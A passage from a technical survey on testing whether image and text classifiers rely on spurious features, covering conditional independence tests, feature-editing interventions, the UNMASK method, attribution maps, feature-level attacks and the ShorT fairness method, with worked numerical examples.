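The classifier that errs only at mislabelled training points shows this most clearly. An attack can move every test image onto one of those points, which makes the unweighted error 100%. But the original data distribution gives those points zero probability, so each error has a weight of zero. If the test labels are correct, the weighted error estimate and the test error are both zero. The statistical test therefore correctly finds no dependence on the test set, even though the classifier has memorised every wrong label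 in its training set.

This protection requires correct weights, which nobody has for the pixel-by-pixel attacks in most of these experiments. Even with correct weights, the test does not identify which feature an attack changed. The statistic T depends only on which images the classifier gets wrong before and after the attack, and on the weights of those errors. If one classifier recognises cats by their whiskers and another by the sofas they sit on, but both make the same errors on the original and altered images, T is the same for both. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to change the sofa without changing the cat.

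## Testing for reliance on a known spurious feature

Several tests can check whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature, such as the metal token on an X-ray or the word "never" in a sentence. In this section, Z is the suspected feature, Y is the true label and Ŷ is the prediction, which may be a class or a score. Some tests measure the association between Ŷ and Z in existing data, while others alter Z and record any change in Ŷ.

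### Holding the true label fixed

The usual null hypothesis is that Ŷ and Z are independent given Y:

P(Ŷ, Z | Y) = P(Ŷ | Y) × P(Z | Y).

For the X-ray network, this means that among patients with pneumonia, the predictions have the same distribution whichever hospital's token is in the image, and likewise among patients without pneumonia.

The test would also reject sound networks if it didn't condition on Y. Suppose a network uses only the lungs and, at each hospital, flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the network flags 34% of patients at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. Its predictions are associated with the token only because both are associated with the disease. The difference disappears when the analyst compares patients with the same label.

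*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) calls a test of this null hypothesis the *partial confounder test*. The null hypothesis of the *full confounder test* is that Ŷ and Y are independent given Z, which would mean the predictions contain no information about the label beyond what Z supplies.

*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests and interpreted a low partial p-value as evidence that the predictions depend on the suspect feature, and a low full p-value as evidence that the feature does not entirely drive them. The X-ray network of Zech and colleagues would probably produce low p-values in both tests, because it scored better when the hospital varied but also ranked patients better than chance within each hospital.

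The predictions should come from examples that the classifier did not train on. If a network has memorised its training labels, Ŷ equals Y on every training example, so Ŷ cannot depend on Z there once Y is fixed.

### When this is the wrong null hypothesis

A classifier that ignores Z satisfies the null hypothesis only if the features it uses are independent of Z given Y. This independence fails when Z is also correlated with the severity of the disease. Suppose technicians X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves its own marker on the image. Among patients with pneumonia, 80% of those with the portable marker have a severe case, compared with 20% of the rest. A network that uses only the lungs detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, so it flags 89% of pneumonia patients with the portable marker and 71% of those without it. With enough patients, the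 test would reject the null hypothesis even though the network never uses the marker. The analyst would have to condition on severity as well, which is possible only if someone recorded it.

Head motion in brain scans raises the same difficulty. It blurs the images, but *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) points out that motion is also linked to autism. A diagnostic model whose predictions correlate with motion may be using an artefact, a real sign of the condition or both.

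A rejection also does not show how the network obtained information about the hospital. Predictions that depend on the hospital, given the label, could come from the token, the scanner's contrast or the cropping of the image.

The test can also miss a shortcut. If every pneumonia patient came from Mount Sinai and every other patient from NIH, patients with the same label would all come from the same hospital. No test of this null hypothesis could then detect reliance on the token, even though the token would predict the label perfectly.

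### Redrawing the feature given the label

When Y has only a few values, the analyst can shuffle Z among examples with the same label. As a small invented example, take eight patients with pneumonia and eight without, with four from each hospital in both groups. Among the patients with pneumonia, the network flags all four from Mount Sinai and one from NIH. Among the others, it flags three from Mount Sinai and none from NIH. The test then has four steps:

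1. Count the flagged Mount Sinai patients, which gives seven.
2. Shuffle the hospitals among the patients with pneumonia, and separately among those without.
3. Count again, leaving the predictions as they were.
4. Repeat, and find how often the count is at least seven.

Of the 70 × 70 = 4,900 possible arrangements, 25 give a count of seven, the highest possible, so the one-sided p-value is 0.005. With more patients, the analyst draws random shuffles and calculates the p-value as in the simplest shuffled-order test of Oren and colleagues. If some patients have several X-rays, the analyst should shuffle patients rather than individual images, because images of one patient are not independent.

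The *conditional randomisation test* draws new values of Z instead of shuffling the existing ones. It assumes that the distribution of the redrawn variable is known under the null hypothesis (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2019, *Conditional Independence Testing using Generative Adversarial Networks*). Here, the analyst draws each new Z from P(Z | Y), recalculates the statistic and compares it with the original. This is practical if the dataset's designers assigned the feature at random, for example by giving 90% of cats and 30% of dogs a sofa background. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate P(Z | Y).

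Shuffling within labels is impossible if Y is continuous, such as an intelligence score, because hardly any two people have the same value. Spisak's partial confounder test handles this case with a method that Berrett and colleagues devised:

1. Fit a model of Z given Y. This is a smooth curve with random variation around it if Z is a number, or a multinomial logistic regression if Z is a category.
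2. Generate shuffled versions of Z, choosing each arrangement with a probability proportional to how well it fits that model.
3. Measure the association between Ŷ and Z with R², the share of variance that one explains in the other.
4. Compare the original R² with those of the shuffled versions.

The shuffles in step 2 swap values between pairs of people. Suppose Z is age, and write q for the fitted density of age given the score. The odds of swapping the ages of persons i and j are

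q(zⱼ | yᵢ) × q(zᵢ | yⱼ) to q(zᵢ | yᵢ) × q(zⱼ | yⱼ).

If the swapped ages fit half as well as the original ones, the probability of a swap is 1/3. Repeated swaps preserve the relationship between age and the true score but remove any other link between age and the predictions. The method does not require retraining the classifier or assuming anything about the distribution of the predictions.

Spisak measured the test's power in simulations, with 100 runs for each setting. The ranges below cover different strengths of association between the variables:

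| Examples | Power when Z explains about 4% of the variance in Ŷ | Power when Z explains about 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7–44% | 38–84% |
| 100 | 17–54% | 75–98% |
| 500 | 84–100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 94–100% | 100% |

The false rejection rate stayed near or below 5% except when the variables were extremely far from normally distributed.

The test then helped evaluate two ways of removing suspect features from brain-scan models. Regression subtracts the part of each brain measurement that the suspect feature predicts. COMBAT adjusts measurements from different groups to make them comparable.

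| Model's target | Suspect feature | Correction | Partial p-value | Full p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence score | Age group | None | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Intelligence score | Age group | COMBAT | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | None | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | COMBAT | 0.009 | below 0.0001 |
| Autism | Head motion | None | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
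| Autism | Head motion | Regression | below 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Autism | Head motion | COMBAT | 0.59 | below 0.0001 |

Regression made the problem with head motion worse. The R² between predictions and motion rose from 0.111 to 0.359, and the direction of the relationship reversed, while the R² between predictions and diagnosis fell from 0.126 to 0.02. Spisak suggests that the correction removed real signs of autism along with the artefact. The full confounder test gave a p-value of 0.1, which is compatible with a model driven entirely by motion, but the test may have lacked power because so little diagnostic signal was left.

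A simple model of Z may fit badly when the analyst conditions on many variables at once, such as diagnosis, age, sex and severity. Bellot and van der Schaar instead train a neural network to generate the new values. They train it against a second network, which learns to distinguish the generated values from real ones. They prove that the false rejection rate exceeds its target by less than the generator's loss against the best possible second network. The analyst can measure the loss only against the second network that training produced, so a low measured loss doesn't guarantee that the false rejection rate is close to its target.

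### Kernel statistics

R² and differences between averages can miss dependence. Suppose that, among patients with pneumonia, a network gives every NIH image a score of 0.5 and gives Mount Sinai images scores of 0.1 and 0.9 equally often. The averages are identical, but the scores depend on the hospital. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect this by comparing how similar each pair of images is in score with whether they come from the same hospital.

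If Y has only a few values, a conditional version is easy to build:

1. Calculate HSIC between Ŷ and Z separately for each label.
2. Average the results, weighting each label by its number of examples.
3. Shuffle Z within each label and recalculate the average many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with an average at least as high as the original.

In the 16-patient example, with a similarity of 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, HSIC is about 0.18 in both groups. The p-value is 0.020 instead of 0.005 because HSIC does not depend on the direction of an association, so the test also counts arrangements where the network flags more NIH patients.

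For continuous Y, one approach groups similar values of Y and shuffles within the groups. The *kernel conditional independence test* instead removes from the similarity tables whatever Y can explain. Let K be the centred table for Ŷ and Y together, L the table for Z and M the table for Y. For a small number ε, the test calculates

R = ε(M + εI)⁻¹,

then uses Tr(RKR × RLR)/n as its statistic. Multiplying by R shrinks patterns that vary smoothly with Y and leaves the others almost unchanged. A large result means that examples with similar predictions also have similar values of Z, beyond what their labels explain.

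These statistics detect more kinds of dependence, but the result can change with the bandwidth. Bellot and van der Schaar also cite evidence that the power of kernel tests falls rapidly as the number of variables grows.

### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the difficulty with continuous Y is unavoidable. Suppose a test of whether Ŷ and Z are independent given a continuous Y falsely rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution where the null hypothesis is true. Its power is then at most 5% against every distribution where the null hypothesis is false, so it is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

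A finite sample does not contain repeated values of a continuous Y, so any test of whether Ŷ and Z are independent given Y has to compare examples with similar values of Y. But Ŷ and Z could both depend on the twentieth decimal place of Y. They would then be associated among examples with nearly equal Y, even though they are independent given its exact value. Without further assumptions, the data cannot distinguish this case from a classifier that uses Z, so a test that limits false positives under every such pattern cannot reliably detect use of Z.

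The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable has only a few values. Shah and Peters note that the analyst can then test independence separately for each value and combine the results. Shuffling within labels is therefore valid for an ordinary classifier, whatever the shape of the distributions. The theorem applies once the analyst also conditions on age or a severity score. It also applies to the full confounder test when Z is continuous, as with head motion, because that test conditions on Z.

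Practical tests avoid the theorem by assuming more:

| Test | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Shuffling within labels | Y has only a few values |
| Conditional randomisation | The analyst knows P(Z given Y) |
| Partial confounder test | The fitted model of Z given Y is accurate |
| Learned generator | The generated values of Z closely follow P(Z given Y) |
| Kernel conditional independence test | The sample is large enough for its approximation to hold |
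| Generalised covariance measure | Regressions predict the averages of Ŷ and Z from Y accurately enough |

Shah and Peters proposed the *generalised covariance measure*. The analyst predicts Ŷ from Y and Z from Y with any regression method, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each example to get rᵢ. The statistic is √n times the average of the rᵢ, divided by their standard deviation. Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The analyst can therefore judge the test by how well the regressions predict. But the test detects only dependence that makes the average product differ from zero, so it would miss the dependence in the pneumonia scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

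### Changing only the suspect feature

An intervention avoids the problem of severity, because replacing a marker does not change the patient's lungs. The analyst edits Z in each test input, runs the classifier on both versions and counts the predictions that change. If the classifier is deterministic, a single changed prediction shows that the edit affected the output. It remains uncertain how often this happens and whether the edit changed anything besides Z.

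Suppose an analyst replaces the NIH token with the Mount Sinai token in 500 X-rays. The prediction changes from healthy to pneumonia in 40 and from pneumonia to healthy in 10. If changes were equally likely in both directions, about 25 would go each way. The observed difference of 30 is 30/√50 ≈ 4.2 standard errors from zero. Editing can also leave visible seams, so the analyst should repeat the experiment with an irrelevant patch of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If that changes only 11 predictions, six one way and five the other, the token matters more than the editing.

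This test can miss a network's reliance on the hospital even when a conditional independence test would detect it. Most other regions of an X-ray also reveal the hospital, so replacing the token might change few predictions even if the network used the hospital heavily.

Analysts can rarely prove that an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, but Tanaka and colleagues found a case where they can. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem, from a sample of the values that the algorithms try to minimise. Both algorithms use only the order of these values. In the *Rubber Ruler Test*, the analyst stretches the values with a random function that preserves their order, so the algorithms behave exactly as before. The model's R² nevertheless fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching had an R² of 0.45 before and after.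 When Tanaka and colleagues tested algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching could change the right answer, so a drop in R² no longer proved that the model relied on a shortcut.

### UNMASK: from proposed cues to edited text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combine association tests and interventions for text classifiers. Their main experiments use MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier work had established which shortcuts each uses.

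UNMASK first gives 5,000 training examples, without their labels, to the language model GPT-4o, which proposes superficial cues. GPT-4o writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by testing whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and 172 remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

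The next stage uses Fisher's exact test to check whether each cue is associated with a label. A cue must also raise the odds of the label by a factor of at least 1.5, and the association must recur in a held-out 30% of the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava then rank the remaining cues by strength, coverage and precision, and keep ten.

A cue can be associated with a label in the data without the model using it. UNMASK therefore measures how often the model predicts that label on examples that contain the cue but have a different label. It compares this rate with the rate on examples without the cue, using a one-sided *two-proportion z-test*.

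As an invented example, suppose the cue is "never" and the associated label is contradiction. Among 400 examples whose true label is something else, the model predicts contradiction for 60 of the 200 with the cue and 30 of the 200 without it. The rates are 30% and 15%, and the overall rate is 22.5%. The test statistic is

z = (0.30 − 0.15)/√(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6,

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002.

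This screen combines all the examples whose label is not contradiction, so it conditions only loosely on the true label. If "never" were more common in neutral pairs than in entailments, and the model mistook neutral pairs for contradictions more often than it did entailments, the rates could differ even if the model ignored "never". Comparing the rates separately for each true label would avoid this. The screen also uses training data, where a model that has memorised the labels makes too few errors to reveal a cue. In the MNLI experiment, all ten cues passed the threshold of 0.01 for both models.

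The last test is an intervention in which GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code that detects the cue checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being given the correct one. A paired t-test then compares the model's probability for the label associated with the cue before and after the edit. A cue counts as verified if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

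Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three training seeds. Five of the ten appear here:

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
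| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

A strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava draw this conclusion from the last row, but the row is weak evidence for it. BERT's drop there is almost as large as its drop for negation, and the test used only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate the test's power at 34%, so it would probably miss an effect of that size.

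Imperfect edits could also inflate the drops. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from MNLI and found that 45 preserved the label under a strict reading. If a sound model lowered its probability for the original label from 0.9 to 0.1 on the other 10%, the average drop would be 8 points, as large as some of the measured effects. This is less of a concern for three of the cues, because the same edits lowered RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points. Edits often remove several cues at once, so a drop may also overstate the effect of any one cue.

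The results on other datasets show why the analyst still has to decide whether a verified cue is spurious. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten cues passed the test for both models. Most were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, but the largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, none of the 13 testable cues, words like "excellent" and "awful", passed, although all were strongly associated with the labels. The model's answer did not change when GPT-4o expressed the same opinion differently.

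Ravuru and Srivastava then used the cues to retrain the models. Their strongest method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set where shared words are misleading, from 52.4 to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6%. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy on the combination of identity group and label where a model was least accurate. Retraining BERT's final layer raised this figure from 59.0 to 71.8%. The published result for the same approach with human-labelled groups was 70.1%.

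They also compared other ways of finding cues, retraining BERT in the same way. Single-word statistics gave 64.8% accuracy, or 68.2% after UNMASK's association tests, and GPT-4o's suggestions without those tests gave 65.1%. But with another retraining method, single-word statistics did better than UNMASK (69.3% vs. 66.0%). These accuracies therefore depend on the retraining method as well as the quality of the cues.

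### Correcting for the number of cues tested

An analyst who tests 50 cues that a model does not use, each at the 5% level, should expect 2.5 false rejections. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 92%. The p-value of 0.0002 for "never" is much weaker evidence if "never" had the lowest p-value of 50 cues tested.

The Bonferroni correction for 50 tests multiplies the unrounded p-value of 0.00016 by 50, giving 0.008, which is still significant at the 5% level. The correction limits the probability of at least one false rejection to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

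The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which UNMASK uses for its association tests, limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.05/50, and rejects the null hypothesis for the k smallest. Suppose the five smallest are as follows and the other 45 are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
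|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Two cues count as evidence of reliance under Bonferroni, and four do under Benjamini–Hochberg. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. Cues often overlap (for example, "more than two shared words" and "more than half the words shared"). Dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, makes the procedure valid under any dependence, but then only the first cue passes.

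The number of tests has to include every cue the analyst tried, including those dropped after a disappointing result. It should also include the later stages of a procedure like UNMASK, whose final t-tests use a fixed threshold of 0.01 for each of ten cues. Based on the p-values that Ravuru and Srivastava report for one seed of each model, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 would eliminate one cue for BERT and one for RoBERTa. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 5% level would keep them all.

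## Comparison with other ways of finding shortcuts

An analyst has to suspect a metal token before testing whether an X-ray network relies on it. Some other methods search for features that nobody suspects. Others also start from a suspected feature, but measure how much harm the network's reliance on it does.

### Data where the correlation changes

The most direct check is to score a classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, or predicts the wrong one. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark for this from four dog breeds and six backgrounds. It produced about 152,000 realistic pictures with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to discard those without a dog.

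In the hard version of their one-to-one task, 97% of the images in one training set and 87% in another show bulldogs in a jungle, dachshunds on mountains, Labradors in snow and corgis in a desert. The remaining images show dogs of every breed on a beach. The test images give each breed another breed's background, so all the bulldogs are on mountains and all the dachshunds are in snow.

If the two training sets are equally large, a classifier that used only the background would score about 94% on new images like the training images and 0% on the test images. A standard ResNet50 scored 98 to 99% on images like the training images and 71.3% on the test images, so it had learned a good deal about the dogs but still often made mistakes because of the background. The errors fit this explanation, because it classified many of the dachshunds in snow as Labradors.

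A harder task pairs groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds and then swaps the groups. The same network scored 58.7% on the hard version, and the best of five training methods meant to reduce such errors reached 68.9%.

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, since a dachshund in snow might be harder to recognise. Mistaking the dachshund for the breed usually shown in snow during training is better evidence. Lynch and colleagues chose their difficulty levels based on how badly a standard classifier did, so their results do not show how much shortcuts reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

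The approach's main weakness is that someone has to decide which correlation to break. A network that passed every background test could still rely on collars. *Spawrious* also tests training methods, because the classifier must first be trained on the dataset's images. To check a finished X-ray network, a hospital would need X-rays in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the disease.

### Attribution maps

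An attribution map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the classifier's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. The evaluator then looks for high-scoring regions that should not affect the output.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested post hoc explanations on networks whose shortcuts they had created. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of prepubescent children and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it changed the network's answer to "pre-puberty" on more than 85% of the X-rays it had placed in other categories, and they required a figure below 10% for the comparison network.

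They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Attribution method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

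The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but also to some extent when the network does not. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The methods were also unreliable when the spurious feature was a blurred background instead of a visible object.

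An evaluator who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. On such images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two bone-age networks, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But this difference rarely helps an evaluator, who seldom has a second network known to be free of the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only TCAV lowered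 the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user defines in advance.

It is still unclear whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature that the user does not already know about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation in this setting, and argues that some of them may be effective. But *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) found discouraging results in a larger comparison of 16 attribution methods. It trained networks to give a wrong answer whenever a certain patch appeared in the image, then checked whether each method's map matched the position of the patch. Most of the methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the network.

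### Attacks with recognisable features

The pixel-level attacks behind the dispute over non-robust features usually look like noise, so they seldom tell a person what the classifier has learned. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, designed attacks that people can describe:

1. Choose the true class and the wrong answer to aim for, such as "bee" and "fly".
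2. Adjust the internal values of an image generator until it draws a patch that makes the classifier answer "fly" when pasted into many different photographs of bees.
3. Look for a familiar object in the patches.
4. Paste an ordinary photograph of that object into photographs of bees, and check whether the answer still changes.

The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles that resembled a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence. Pasting in a traffic light changed the label to fly, with 97% confidence. This test is needed because a generated patch may work through some hidden pattern instead of the circles that a person notices.

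The examples do not show how often such an object fools the classifier. For most of the attacks, the researchers used up to ten natural patches and showed the six of 50 photographs where confidence in the wrong answer rose most. To measure the effect, an evaluator would have to choose the object in advance, then test both it and an unrelated object of the same size on new photographs. Even then, the traffic light would be a spurious feature in the sense used here only if something like it appeared with flies in the training data.

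In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested the approach on a network with 12 planted triggers: four patches, four visual styles and four natural objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". Feature-level attacks helped people most on average among seven existing methods that generate images to reveal such triggers.

Planted triggers are useful because the right answer is known, but they may be easier to find than ordinary shortcuts. The patches changed the network's answer in 92 to 98% of images, compared with 31 to 43% for the natural objects.

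The method fails when the generator cannot produce the relevant feature or when nobody recognises it in the patch. For example, a generator trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to produce a radiology token.

### Generated images that differ in one feature

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presented Detect, a method that changes one feature of a generated image at a time. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal channels. Ideally, each channel controls one visible property, such as the lighting or the height of the eyebrows.

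Detect first finds the channels that most affect the classifier's score. It changes one of them, generates a new image and records whether the score falls by at least 40%. A vision-language model then compares the original and new images. For a glasses classifier, if the score fell but the glasses stayed the same, Detect counts the changed feature as spurious.

Two glasses detectors tested this way had almost the same test accuracy, 99.7% for a ResNet50 and 99.2% for a vision transformer called SWAG. Of the channels that influenced the ResNet50, 65% controlled the glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. When generated images are counted instead of channels, the shares are 79% and 33%. SWAG responded to properties such as face width and exposure, while ResNet50 responded to eyebrow height and clothing.

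These shares do not directly measure how much shortcut learning there is. Detect counts any irrelevant feature that affects the score, even if it does not predict the label in the training data, so sensitivity to exposure could be ordinary fragility rather than a shortcut. The score can also fall by 40% without changing the classifier's answer.

The method depends on the generator's ability to change one thing at a time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is imperfect. If the channel for eyebrows also makes the glasses' frames thinner, a sound classifier could appear to use eyebrows. They also caution that a general vision-language model cannot reliably judge which features are relevant in medical images.

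Their study compares Detect with SpRAy, an older method that groups similar attribution maps to find recurring patterns in a classifier's decisions. The maps formed a nearly continuous spread instead of clear groups, and many highlighted the area around the glasses, so it was unclear whether the classifier was using the glasses or something beside them. This is only weak evidence that Detect is better in general, because the researchers wrote their own version of SpRAy, judged its groups by eye and did not test it on a planted shortcut.

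### Retraining with more or less of an attribute

Some attributes are hard to classify as spurious. Older patients are more likely to have many diseases, so a network that uses age may be right to do so. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the network less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Their method, ShorT, has five steps:

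1. Train a network to predict both the disease and the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Repeat the training many times, varying how strongly the age task shapes those features. A negative setting pushes the network to discard information about age.
3. Freeze each network and train a simple predictor of age on its features. A larger error means that the features contain less information about age.
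4. Measure how much each network's detection rate and false alarm rate change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether these disparities shrink across the networks as the information about age decreases.

They trained 125 networks, using five seeds for each of 25 settings, to find effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They then repeated the experiment after removing some training patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks with less information about age had smaller disparities.

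| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Mean AUC | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The experiment also shows that finding information about age in a network does not establish that the network uses age as a shortcut. Among networks whose features predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

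In a separate test on skin conditions, the networks were much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. The correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause. The null result only weakly supports that conclusion, because the correlation is close to the −0.224 that they accept as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and roughly a hundred networks per experiment are too few to tell the two apart.

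The p-values treat the networks as independent observations, but all the networks in an experiment are scored on the same patients. A low p-value is therefore evidence about the training setup, but it does not account for the possibility that the sample of patients is unusual. It also does not show whether a particular trained network uses the shortcut. ShorT can mislead if the retraining barely changes how much information about age the networks encode, or if some groups have too few patients. It cannot be used if nobody recorded the attribute.

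### The methods side by side

Neither the 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues nor the 2026 comparison with SpRAy includes the adversarial independence test of Werpachowski and colleagues, so neither can be used to rank it against the other methods. A ranking would mean little anyway, because the test is used to answer a different question.

| Method | Question answered | Must the feature be known? | Data and access needed | Valid p-value? | Main blind spot |
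|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial independence test | Does the model depend on this test set? | No, it does not look for features | Labelled test images and the model's answers on altered copies | Yes, if the density weights are correct | Any shortcut that also works on the test set |
| Conditional independence tests | Are predictions related to the feature among examples with the same label? | Yes | Predictions, labels and a record of the feature | Yes, if the label has few values or the test's assumptions hold | A feature that always accompanies the label |
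| Reversed-correlation data | Does accuracy survive when the feature stops predicting the label? | Yes | New or resampled labelled data | Only for the drop in accuracy, not for its cause | Correlations that nobody thought to break |
| Attribution maps | Which pixels influence this prediction? | In practice, yes | Usually the model's gradients, and images that contain the feature | No | Unsuspected features and ones without a clear location |
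| Feature-level attacks | Which recognisable objects can cause a chosen error? | No, but a person must recognise it | Usually the model's gradients, and an image generator | No | Features that the generator cannot draw |
| Feature-aware test generation | Which single changes lower the model's score? | No | A suitable generator, a judge of relevance, and gradients or thousands of queries | No | Features that the generator cannot change separately |
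| ShorT | Do disparities follow the amount of information about an attribute? | Yes | Training data with the attribute recorded, and many retrained models | Approximately, for the training setup | Shortcuts that do not affect the chosen disparity |

An evaluator can still get a valid p-value when the method used to find a shortcut does not supply one. For example, if an attack suggests that a classifier associates traffic lights with flies, the evaluator can test that one association on images that were not used to find it.

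### Three faulty X-ray networks

An ordinary test set of new patients is enough to detect that a network has memorised individual training images, so none of the methods in the table is needed for this. The adversarial test should not reject on such a test set, and the methods for finding shortcuts look for features that recur across patients.

If the test set accidentally includes other X-rays of the training patients, the network depends on the test set, and the adversarial test could in principle detect this dependence. But comparing the patient lists is much easier and more reliable.

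If the developers tuned the network's design on the test set, only the adversarial test, of the methods in the table, checks for this directly. A version that scored best on it by luck need not rely on any particular feature, so the other methods may have nothing to find.

The adversarial test may well miss it too. In the earlier example with thirty versions and 1,000 images, the expected difference was about a third of the size required for the test to reject. Technicians position patients carefully, so centring could also cause a false alarm, as it may have on CIFAR-10. Testing the classifier on new patients from the same hospitals, whose images the developers have never used for tuning, would be a better check.

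The third network relies on a token that appears in both the training and the test data. Its test error is low and the adversarial test has no reason to reject, but several other methods can flag it:

- A conditional independence test should detect the link between predictions and hospital, given enough patients, but it cannot trace the link to the token.
- Test data with the same pneumonia prevalence at both hospitals should lower the network's AUC.
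- Attribution maps may highlight the token, but they may also do so for a network that ignores it.
- Feature-level attacks and generated images could reveal the token if the generator had learned to draw it from X-rays.
- ShorT could show whether gaps in error rates between hospitals shrink as the networks lose information about the hospital. It would not show that the token is the source of that information.

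Swapping the tokens between images, as in the intervention tests, is the most direct way to check the token itself.

### The order of the checks

The evaluator should check the test set first, because a problem there can distort everything that follows. After that, it makes sense to go from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Compare the patient lists and remove anyone who appears in both the training and the test data. Then compare the training error with the test error.
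2. Ask how the developers used the test set. If its scores guided any choices, get new patients from the same hospitals. Use the adversarial test only if that is impossible, the test set is large and shifted images are about as common as the originals.
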